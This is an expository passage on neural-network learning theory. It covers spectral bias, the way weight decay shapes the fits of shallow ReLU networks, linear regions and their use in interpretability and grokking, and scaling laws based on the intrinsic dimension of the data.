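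In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) analyse the version with fixed corners without assuming infinite width. They prove that with n neurons, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows like n⁴. For a hundred neurons, this is a hundred million times a constant. Adding neurons lets the network express finer zigzags, but the finest ones take increasingly long to learn.

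The fixed kernel does not explain the experiment with disturbed weights. In the wide limit, the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights, so opposite disturbances have opposite effects and the average strength of a wave cannot fall. The loss of the fast waves must come from something the limit leaves out. One possible cause is that a small change in an early layer of a deep network shifts the corners that later layers produce, which affects a fast wave more than a slow one.

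### Two ways to remove the bias

If the eigenvalues cause the bias, then changing them should change the order of learning. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, did this by changing the input. They worked with networks that take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so that the weights store a picture. Trained directly on positions, such networks produce blurred pictures. The researchers replaced each position v with a list of waves,

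cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), …, cos(2πb_m·v), sin(2πb_m·v)

where the frequencies b₁, …, b_m are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Two neighbouring pixels have nearly the same position, but the fast waves in their lists can have quite different values. Correcting the colour of one pixel then has less effect on its neighbours, and the eigenvalues of fast patterns rise.

Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of the pixels in each picture and tested them on the rest. They scored the results on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of ten points means a tenfold reduction in squared error. The new inputs raised the score from 19.32 to 25.57 for photographs and from 18.40 to 30.47 for pictures of text, reducing squared error by factors of about 4 and 16. In a smaller experiment with one input, the fixed-kernel formula also accurately predicted how the choice of waves would affect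 training and test error.

When the network had 32 training points, adding more high-frequency content always made training error fall faster, but the error on other points was lowest at an intermediate setting. Beyond that setting, the network overfitted. The spread of the random frequencies mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. The spread is in effect an assumption about how fast the target varies, and the researchers had to choose it for each dataset, which they did by testing on separate examples. Letting gradient descent adjust the frequencies along with the weights did not improve the results.

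Hong and colleagues changed the activation function instead. Their hat function rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line, falls back to 0 and stays there, so one neuron can make a tent that would take three ReLU neurons. If the hats are as narrow as the grid requires, each overlaps only its nearest neighbours, and a zigzag does not need large weights that almost cancel. They proved that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest then stays bounded however many neurons there are, and predicted that networks of hats would have no spectral bias.

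They tested this on a target made of the same ten frequencies Rahaman and colleagues had used. A six-layer ReLU network reached a training loss of about 10^(−3) after 80,000 passes through the data, whereas hat networks reached 10^(−22) after 800, and their error fell rapidly at every frequency. The two kinds of network had different starting weights and learning rates, so the activation function may not account for the whole difference. The proof covers only one hidden layer with fixed corners. Still, the prediction they derived from the eigenvalues held in deep networks, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

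On some tasks, networks evidently do not need the particular spectral bias that ReLU gives them. The pictures improved without it, and Hong and colleagues cite a study in which hat functions also made image classifiers more accurate. Many researchers have suggested that large networks generalize well because spectral bias leads them to simple functions. These results raise a difficulty for that claim, because if the bias were essential, removing it should make networks worse on new data.

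But the pictures are a special case, because the training pixels lie close together and carry no noise, so any fast variation in them is real. When the training values are noisy, the bias can be useful. Hong and colleagues took a slow wave as the true target and added a fainter wave, two to five times as fast, to the training values. When the added wave was fast enough, the ReLU network learned the true target before it learned the noise. The hat network's error followed nearly the same course whatever the frequency of the noise. A preference for slow variation helps when the noise varies faster than the target, but hurts when the target itself has fine detail. Some bias is probably needed whenever examples are sparse, but an ordinary ReLU network does not have the right amount for every target.

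### What the bias explains

Spectral bias is a good explanation for why networks often fit noise late in training. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two handwritten digits, with a wave added to the labels as noise. When the wave was fast, the error on clean labels dipped early, then rose as the network fitted the noise. Making the fast wave stronger hardly changed the lowest point of the dip. A slow wave did lasting damage because the network learned it along with the true labels. These results also explain why stopping training early can help.

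Pictures blur for the same reason, at least in networks that take a pixel's position as input. For these networks the picture is the target function, so image frequency and response frequency are the same.

Generalization is harder to explain because it depends on the target. Xu and colleagues compared images with the parity function, the product of ten inputs that are each −1 or 1. Changing any one input reverses the output, so parity has no slow part. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. With so few examples, fast variation can look like slow variation, much as a wheel filmed at too few frames per second appears to turn slowly. The network fitted these false slow waves, and its output differed from parity at almost all frequencies. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, by contrast, slow waves dominate the true labels, so fitting slow variation first helps the network generalize.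 Xu and colleagues could measure these real targets along only one direction through the space of images at a time, but the case for Barron's theorem includes no measurement of real targets.

Slower functions do not always generalize better. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes that improved a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to make its function faster overall but slower near the examples of each class. The formula exp(−ηλt) does not capture this difference between regions, because it describes how quickly errors on the training examples shrink, not which function the network has reached between those examples by the end of training.

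### Depth, features and the meaning of frequency

*Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that a preference for slow variation cannot explain the advantage of depth, and the evidence supports this. Xu and colleagues found the preference in networks with one hidden layer, and the calculation with corners also needs only one.

The fixed kernel also leaves out feature learning, the changes in what hidden neurons respond to. Without these changes, a network loses the advantage over fixed features that Barron proved. Spectral bias also appeared in finite networks, with layers of 256 neurons. But the exact rates are derived in the infinite-width limit, and *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) notes that they give little guidance on how to redesign a network of finite width.

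What counts as slow also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane and defined the target as a sum of waves along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve, so the network could fit a fast wave with a slow function. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) proposes that training very deep networks in the fixed-kernel regime favours the main patterns of variation in the dataset, and that the preference for low frequencies is a special case of this.

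*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) examines models that turn random noise into a picture in gradual steps. The pictures from a fully trained model had too much slow variation from pixel to pixel and too little fast variation. In a small test with one slow and one fast pattern, the fast pattern did not appear at any point in training. The argument about response frequency does not apply directly to this result, even though it looks like spectral bias, because the result concerns image frequency and these models take a noisy picture as input, not the position of a pixel. A rule based on the main patterns in the data might cover this case, since neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike.

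Newer designs can weaken the bias but have drawbacks. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn their activation functions, often as splines. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that these networks fit fast waves within a few iterations and have more even eigenvalues, but that training can become less stable and very fine splines may amplify noise. Changing the training method has given mixed results. A 2025 review, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, reports that the bias persists under quasi-Newton methods, which also use curvature information. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that networks trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, learn the main patterns in the data at more even rates, but this finding is not about Fourier frequencies.

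There is less evidence for this bias in transformers. *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a study of convolutional networks, does not settle whether image transformers share the bias, but conjectures that theirs is weaker. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves, under assumptions about attention, that a trained transformer's internal representations come to favour low frequencies as its input gets longer. This happens while the model reads a text with its weights already fixed, and the proof does not cover training.

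Text poses a more basic problem, because words do not lie along a line on which a function could vary slowly or quickly. One substitute is to treat the input as a list of values, each −1 or 1, and write the function as a weighted sum of products of those values. A function counts as simple if most of the weight falls on products of only a few inputs. Parity is at the opposite extreme, because it is a single product of all the inputs. A related measure is how often changing one input symbol changes the output, but *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that the average of this measure fails to capture the simplicity of language models.

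*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that language models learn common tokens (words or pieces of words) substantially earlier than rare ones. But frequency here means how often a token occurs, not how quickly a function varies, and the use of a common word can depend on context as abruptly as parity depends on its inputs.

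## Splines and linear regions in trained ReLU networks

Spectral bias does not fully determine which of the many functions that fit the training examples a network learns. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians can describe quite precisely which of these functions training should tend to produce, as long as something keeps the weights small.

The usual means is weight decay. Instead of the error alone, training minimises

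error on the examples + (λ/2)·(sum of the squared weights)

where λ is a small positive number. With plain gradient descent, every step then also shrinks each weight by a small, fixed proportion. Engineers use weight decay for networks of all sizes, including large language models, and commonly leave the biases out of the penalty.

### The cost of a bend

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this penalty means for a function of one input. A neuron contributes a·ReLU(wx + b) to the output and ½(a² + w²) to the sum of squares. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so training can rebalance a and w without affecting the fit. Since ½(a² + w²) is at least |a||w|, with equality when |a| = |w|, the neuron's smallest possible penalty is |a||w|.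 This is also the size of the change it makes to the output's slope at its corner.

Weight decay therefore penalizes bending. If all the corners are in different places, the total penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. For a function with any number of corners, or a smooth curve that needs infinitely many, this sum becomes ∫|f″(x)| dx.

Straight lines need a correction. The function f(x) = x does not bend at all, but a network has to build it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), at a cost of 2. The exact theorem, for networks of unlimited width with unpenalised biases, is that the lowest cost of a function f equals

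max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right. A neuron is active on only one side of its corner, so it contributes to only one of these two slopes. A neuron of cost 1 changes their sum by exactly 1, up or down, and the total cost therefore cannot be less than the size of the sum. For f(x) = x, both slopes are 1 and the sum is 2.

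It follows that no function that fits a set of examples has a lower penalty than one that connects them with straight lines, given suitable slopes beyond the outermost points. The data fix the average slope between each pair of neighbours. The slope of any function that fits must either equal this average somewhere between them or take values both above and below it, so it must change in total by at least as much as the slope of the straight pieces. The choice of end slopes can matter. For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the full straight line has a penalty of 2, while ReLU(x) also fits and has a penalty of 1. Many later papers avoid this complication by adding an unpenalized linear term to the network, which leaves only ∫|f″|.

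The result does not require unlimited width. Savarese and colleagues note that for N examples, some network with at most N + 1 neurons reaches the lowest value.

### Four examples

Take the points (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The straight pieces between them have slopes −1, 0 and 1, so the slope of any fit has to rise by at least 2. The function

ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 2)

connects the dots at a cost of exactly 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2 it is flat. But the function

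ReLU(1.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 1.5) − 0.5

also passes through all four points and also costs 2. It is a V with its tip at (1.5, −0.5). A third fit uses the curve (x − 1)(x − 2) in the middle and the same straight pieces outside. Its slope rises gradually from −1 to 1, so its cost is 2 as well, though it would take infinitely many neurons. At x = 1.5 the three functions give 0, −0.5 and −0.25, and weight decay has no preference among them.

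Moving the last point to (3, −1) changes the slopes to −1, 0 and −1, so the fit has to bend upwards by 1 and then downwards by 1. Any bend in between would increase the penalty, so joining the points with straight lines gives the only optimal fit.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives the general rule for networks with a free linear term. The rule depends on whether the connected line bends up, bends down or goes straight on at each example except the outermost two. If the line bends in the same direction at two neighbouring examples, an optimal fit may follow any piecewise linear path between them that bends only in that direction, within limits set by extending the adjoining straight pieces. Everywhere else the fit must follow the connected line. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional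 Data*, find that data with many optimal fits are much more common than data with only one, and derive a formula for the fewest corners an optimal fit can have.

Hanin's rule also limits the error this freedom can cause. No optimal fit is ever steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring examples. If the target's slope never exceeds L and m examples lie evenly spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, every optimal fit stays within 2L/m of the target. With L = 1 and 100 examples, the largest error is at most 0.02. Narrow spikes between the samples, which an unrestricted network can produce easily, are heavily penalized here: a tent of height 1 and width 0.02 carries a penalty of 400. Given only the examples and L, no method can improve on the 2L/m generalization guarantee by more than a constant factor, but joining neighbouring examples with straight lines achieves it too.

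### What training finds with one input

The theorem gives a number that experiments can test. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, one with 20 hidden neurons and one with 100, to fit ten points for which the lowest possible cost is 4.35. With λ = 0.00001, both networks reached that cost but learned different functions, as the theorem allows. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers also learned functions that minimise the same cost, though the researchers describe this example as anecdotal.

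A detail of the penalty can settle the choice among equally cheap fits. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, included the biases in the sum of squares. With a free linear term, the cost then becomes

∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx

and exactly one function minimises it for any set of examples. For the four points above, the flat-bottomed fit costs √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650, while the V costs 2·√3.25 ≈ 3.606 and is the unique optimum. The difference is only about 1%, so one might doubt that training would notice it.

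In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment, penalising the biases affected the function that training produced. They trained networks of 200 neurons on a handful of points with λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the neurons lined up at two corners, the fewest that could fit the data. When it excluded them, the corners were scattered and the curve was nearly smooth in one place. With smaller initial weights, both versions produced few corners, so the final function depended on the initial weights as well as the objective.

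The unique optimum also has the fewest possible corners, unless six or more consecutive examples lie on a stretch that bends only one way. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) replaces weight decay with a different penalty. The paper proves that, for any data, the global minima are exactly the networks with one hidden layer that fit the examples with the fewest corners, and so the fewest neurons.

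All these theorems describe global minima, but gradient descent can stop elsewhere. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, studied networks that must output at least 1 for examples of one class and at most −1 for the other. For four examples at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, the minimum value of the objective is 6. Other settings of the weights give values of 7 and 11, and from these, to a first approximation, no small permitted change lowers the objective. Drabik and colleagues prove that adding a linear term that the objective doesn't penalize makes every such stationary point a global minimum, for any one-input data that meet a mild condition. Many modern architectures have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and resemble this term, but a theorem about one input doesn't show whether they help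 large networks for the same reason.

Gradient descent favours particular fits even without weight decay. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) proved that, for very wide networks in the fixed-kernel regime, the change from the starting function to the final one minimises a weighted version of ∫ f″(x)² dx, up to an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the width. The result requires subtracting a suitable straight line from the data first. Because the second derivative is squared, a sharp corner would make the integral infinite, so the bending is spread out. If the starting weights and biases come from uniform distributions and the initial output is zero, the fit is a natural cubic spline, whose pieces join smoothly. With normally distributed starting weights, bending is penalised more heavily the further it lies from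 zero.

For the same four points, a direct calculation gives a natural cubic spline with the value −0.15 at x = 1.5. Its total bending ∫|f″| is 2.4, 20% more than under weight decay, because it spreads its curvature over the whole interval. Jin and Montúfar also report that, on the way to this curve, the network after t steps approximates a smoothing spline, which balances accuracy on the examples against a curvature penalty proportional to 1/t. Stopping early therefore leaves a smoother function, as expected from spectral bias.

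*Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Williams, Trager and colleagues, 2019) shows that the relative size of the starting weights in the two layers decides whether a network is in the fixed-kernel regime. If only the output weights change appreciably, the result is a cubic spline for suitable starting distributions. If the hidden weights adapt, the corners gather at the examples and the fit approaches connected straight lines. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) reports that the corners also gather at the examples at intermediate starting scales. The architecture and the examples alone do not determine the final function, so an explanation of it has to include the penalty and the starting weights.

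### Creases in many dimensions

With several inputs, a neuron's corner becomes a crease. The crease is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, in d dimensions. Weight decay still penalizes each neuron according to the strength of its crease. Apart from its treatment of the biases, this penalty is the Barron norm for ReLU, so weight decay pushes training toward a good fit with a small norm of that kind.

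Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the corresponding formula. Let Rf(w, b) be the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b, where w has length 1. Hospital scanners measure integrals of this kind, and the map from f to Rf is the Radon transform. For an odd number of inputs d and a sufficiently smooth f, the cost with a free linear term is proportional to

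∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b)/∂b^(d+1)| dw db

Roughly, the derivatives measure how much the function's slope changes across each hyperplane, and the integral adds up these amounts. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point and the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

In higher dimensions, some simple functions are much harder to represent with one hidden layer than with two. The function ReLU(1 − |x| − |y|) is a pyramid on a square base, and a network with two hidden layers computes it with five neurons. A network with one hidden layer can approximate it, but the total size of the weights must grow without limit as the approximation improves, however many neurons the network has. This is because the pyramid's edges stop at its corners, while each hidden neuron creates a crease that continues forever, and the other neurons have to cancel the unwanted parts. Ongie and colleagues prove that piecewise linear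 functions that are zero outside a bounded region generally have this problem. A surface of flat triangles through the examples, which is the natural counterpart of connecting the dots, has the same problem wherever an edge stops.

Rounded bumps can have a finite cost in any dimension. For a fixed height, the cost grows like one over the radius, so narrow spikes still have a high cost. A function of d inputs has a finite cost if its derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals. For 100 inputs, this means derivatives up to order 101. Many less smooth functions also have a finite cost, including single ReLU neurons.

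Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, describe the best fits with a representer theorem, which reduces a search over infinitely many possible functions to a search over a finite list of parameters. They minimise a convex measure of error plus this penalty, over all functions for which the penalty is finite, not only those that a finite network computes. If there are N examples with d inputs each, and they suffice to determine a linear function, at least one best fit is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of at most N − d − 1 neurons, plus a linear function. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, 215 neurons are enough.

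The theorem helps explain why very wide networks need not overfit. Once a network has as many neurons as examples, adding more cannot lower the minimum, and the function is limited by the size of the weights rather than the number of neurons. However, the theorem does not show that training finds the small network, or that an optimal fit is unique. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves a comparable result for deep networks, with a bound on the width, and leaves open whether a smaller bound is possible.

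There is less evidence from trained networks with several inputs than from those with one. Some researchers have hoped that large learning rates would have the same effect as weight decay, because training with large steps can settle only where the training error is fairly flat. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) describes how this can fail. In networks with five inputs, raising the learning rate made a larger share of the neurons respond to only a few of the examples, and the weights of the neurons still active grew. A neuron that few examples activate can have large weights without making the training error much less flat.

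### The regions of a small network

Creases also divide the input space. Consider a network with inputs x and y and three hidden neurons:

F(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

The neurons switch on along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. These lines cut the plane into seven parts. The same neurons are on throughout each part, so the output there follows a single linear rule.

| Inputs | Neurons on | Output |
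|---|---|---|
| x < 0, y < 0 | none | 0 |
| x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | 1 | x |
| x < 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | 2 | y |
| x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | 1, 2 | x + y |
| x > 0, y < 0, x + y > 1 | 1, 3 | 2 − x − 2y |
| x < 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2, 3 | 2 − 2x − y |
| x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 − x − y |

Three neurons have eight possible on-off patterns, but neuron 3 cannot be on alone, because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1. The output is 1 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) of the unit square and 0 at the other two. A network without a hidden layer cannot produce these outputs. With the hidden layer, as the table shows, the output rises up to the line x + y = 1 and falls beyond it.

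A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. In a deeper network, a neuron in a later layer receives inputs that are already piecewise linear, so the boundary between its on and off states bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier neurons. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs that produce the same on-off pattern across the hidden neurons still form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A ReLU network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N such patterns.

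Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk put this into the language of splines in 2018. ReLU(w·x + b) is the larger of two linear functions, one of which is always zero. A layer of such neurons is therefore what they call a max-affine spline operator, and a stack of layers computes

F(x) = A(x)·x + b(x)

where A(x) and b(x) stay constant throughout a region. To find A(x), multiply the weight matrices of the layers together, leaving out every neuron that is off. At the point (0.8, 0.7) all three neurons are on, and adding their input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the proportions 1, 1 and −2 gives A = (−1, −1), as in the last row of the table.

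In an image classifier, each row of A(x) corresponds to one class and has one entry per pixel. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret the row as a template that the network compares with the image to score that class. This description is exact, but the template depends on the image. Most of the network's computation goes into choosing the template, which the formula does not explain.

### How many regions there are

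Composing tents shows how quickly depth can multiply straight pieces. Guido Montúfar and colleagues extended the idea to several inputs in 2014. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, some networks have at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons from n and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and four layers of ten neurons, this comes to 875,000. One layer of 40 neurons can produce at most 821.

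Researchers often cited such counts to explain the success of deep networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that typical networks have far fewer patterns than the maximum. They proved that a network with n neurons, d inputs and random starting weights has, on average, at most about n^d on-off patterns, whatever its depth. For 40 neurons and two inputs, this is roughly 1,600, ignoring constants. In their experiments, the bound described networks well both at the start and during training, even when the task was to memorize examples, which should require as many patterns as possible.

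The result undermines the idea that depth helps by creating more regions. Like the sawtooth, a network with the exponential maximum number of regions can be constructed, but neither random weights nor the training methods Hanin and Rolnick tried produced one. A deep network may still compute a more useful function than a shallow one of the same size, even with the same number of regions.

However, the bound is informative only when the network has far fewer inputs than neurons. For 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the bound is about 10^2352, far more than the 2^1000 (about 10^301) on/off patterns that 1,000 neurons can have.

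### Regions as units of explanation

People who study the insides of trained networks can look at single neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers can also look at directions, which are particular combinations of neuron activations. But the layers that follow are not linear, so doubling the activations along a direction may change their meaning as well as their strength.

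In 2022 Sid Black and colleagues proposed linear regions instead, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). They divide the space of a layer's activations according to which neurons in later layers switch on. Within one of the resulting polytopes, the rest of the network applies a single linear rule. They made three predictions:

1. A direction that mixes several meanings should pass through several groups of polytopes that each have one meaning.

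2. Boundaries between polytopes should be denser where the meaning changes.

3. A direction should keep its meaning only within certain polytopes.

To examine the boundaries, the researchers measured how densely polytopes lay along paths between the activations that two images produce. They also scaled activations up and down, and collected clusters of text from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They reported that polytopes could pick out areas with a single meaning where directions could not, and that the density of boundaries reflected differences in meaning. These results support their view that a direction is valid only over a limited range. They are weaker evidence that polytopes are the right units, because distances between activations might be enough to separate the same meanings.

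Large networks have too many regions for anyone to inspect. Even 1,000 neurons have about 10^301 possible on/off patterns. A million images can occupy at most a million of them, and may well occupy nearly that many. Identifying an image's region would then be no more informative than identifying the image. Each region also has its own rule, with 7,850 numbers for 784 pixels and ten classes. Black and colleagues anticipate this problem by treating single polytopes as atoms and groups of neighbouring polytopes as molecules. But a method has to decide which polytopes belong together, and the explanation may depend more on that decision than on the polytopes.

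Current language models lack exact linear regions, because they commonly use smooth activation functions and attention multiplies activations together. One substitute is the Linear Mapping Number of Liu and colleagues, which *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) describes as a generalization of linear regions to any activation function. It measures a network's overall complexity without requiring anyone to read the regions one by one, but it doesn't provide the local rules that made linear regions attractive as explanations.

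### Grokking and the movement of regions

In grokking, a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, proposes an explanation based on linear regions.

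The networks Humayun and colleagues trained included a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a residual network, which has skip connections, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten categories. They tested the networks on ordinary new images and on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Accuracy on the adversarial examples could rise long after the networks had fitted the training images, and sometimes long after they did well on ordinary new ones. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and count it as a form of grokking.

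To track the regions, they estimated how many neuron boundaries cut through a small neighbourhood around an image. The density of boundaries around the training images first fell, then rose, and fell again late in training. During this last phase, the boundaries moved away from the training images and towards the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. The function thus became closer to linear around the images, and its bends were concentrated near the decision boundary. On this account, grokking occurs because a small change to an image no longer moves it across several regions into another class.

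The measurement fits well with the finding of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues that better classifiers vary more slowly near the examples and faster elsewhere. It also avoids the objection about the number of linear regions, since it requires only their density near chosen images. But linearity alone does not make a network robust. The function 100x has a single region, yet a change of 0.01 in x changes its output by 1. A network's slope near an image and the image's distance from the decision boundary matter at least as much as the number of regions. The timing also does not establish a cause. The boundaries between regions may move because the network has found a better solution, and testing this would require an experiment that moves them directly.

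The word "always" in the title also looks too strong. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks of several depths from five random starting points each, for up to 400,000 steps. Four of the five runs grokked at depth 2, after an average delay of 72,000 steps, but none grokked at depth 4. Three of the five grokked at depth 8, after an average delay of about 33,000 steps, though these networks also had residual connections and layer normalization (a rescaling of activations that steadies training). The study attributes the failures at depth 4 to an optimization problem, in which training cannot escape a solution that memorizes the data. An account based on regions would have to predict when the region boundaries get stuck, and their density around the training images is not enough by itself to predict that.

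## Predicting how error falls as models grow

Linear pieces also appear in an explanation of how much networks improve with size. When researchers train a series of networks on plentiful data, the average loss on new examples often falls along a simple curve in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = L_∞ + c·N^(−α)

The floor L_∞ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because data are partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can always guess the next word of a text. The excess loss above this floor falls as a power of N. Researchers call such a curve a neural scaling law. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss follows a straight line with steepness α.

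If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph count as inputs, the classical rate for targets with two bounded derivatives gives an α of about 0.001. Measured values of α for image classifiers are around 0.5.

### From cells to an exponent

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) replace the number of raw inputs with the intrinsic dimension d, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. For example, a position on a winding mountain road takes one coordinate, although the road runs through three-dimensional space. They suppose that a trained network maps its data onto a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, which keeps only the features that matter for the task. With more parameters, the network can then divide this surface more finely.

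Let the surface be a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and suppose that N parameters divide it into about N equal cells. Each cell has side

s = N^(−1/d)

Within a cell, the network computes a linear function. A linear function can match the height and slope of a smooth target but not its curvature, so it misses by an amount proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, behaves the same way above its floor. If the predicted probabilities are slightly wrong, the terms proportional to the mistakes cancel, and the squares of the mistakes remain. Substituting for s gives

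excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d

At d = 8, α is 0.5, and four times as many parameters halve the excess loss. Also in 2020, Kaplan and other colleagues reported an exponent of 0.076 for language models. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. To produce it, d would have to be about 53.

The formula may also explain why the straight line can continue for so long. Halving the side of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 256 for d = 8 and about 9 × 10^15 for d = 53. If performance changes smoothly as the sides halve, it should change smoothly over that whole 2^d-fold range of model sizes.

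The derivation is standard except for the number of cells. A ReLU network can have far more than N linear regions, but Sharma and Kaplan argue that N parameters can adjust only about N regions independently, so they use about N cells. They call the theory conjectural. It also assumes that the target has no special structure. The loss can fall faster if the target does have such structure, so they state the prediction as α ≥ 4/d, with equality in the typical case.

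### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately from α, because the theory could not be tested if d could only be inferred from α. They used the activations of the last hidden layer in trained networks and found the distances r₁ and r₂ from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^(−d). Along a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. The method is fairly accurate up to about d = 20, above which it usually underestimates d.

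The cleanest tests used a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 active inputs. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the teacher on unlimited fresh examples, and found that 4/α matched the measured d almost exactly. The number of inputs was about 5.5/α, partly because random teachers do not make full use of their inputs. When the researchers selected the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers, it fell to 4.6/α.

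Two more experiments tested the reasoning behind the formula. If the loss is the p-th power of the error instead of its square, the same argument gives α = 2p/d, and students of a teacher with d of about 7 followed this rule. The second experiment used the sum of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, whose measured dimensions were 3.0 and 5.3. The combined data had a dimension of about 8. But a student can approximate the two parts separately, so the harder part should determine α, with 4/α near 5, and it did. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the theory predicted how the simple rule α = 4/d would fail.

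Results for real images were more mixed. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 matched the formula well, although even the smallest overfitted somewhat. On three other collections of small images, the loss followed a power law less clearly. Other groups, using stronger networks on CIFAR-10, had measured an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8. These figures fit the formula but come from separate studies of different networks.

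For language, the formula fails as an estimate. In GPT-2 Small, d was above 90, while the formula predicts 53. This is consistent with α ≥ 4/d, but the bound is weak. It guarantees only that about 6 million times as many parameters will halve the loss, while the reported exponent implies 9,000 times as many. Since the method tends to underestimate large dimensions, the true gap may be wider. The first attention layer gave values between 50 and 80, but Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as a success, because that layer does not yet hold what the network needs to predict the next token. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so one number may not describe the data.

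The exponent for language is uncertain. The 2020 formula had no floor, and when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with one in 2022, they obtained an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. That would correspond to a dimension of about 12, which is even further from the measured value.

### Resolution and variance

The same argument applies to the number of training examples D. On a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new point to the nearest example is about D^(−1/d), so more examples also improve the resolution. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). It occurs when either parameters or examples are scarce and the other is effectively unlimited. For networks and targets with bounded slopes, they prove only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), but they expect it to fall as D^(−4/d) when straight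 lines between examples are a good approximation.

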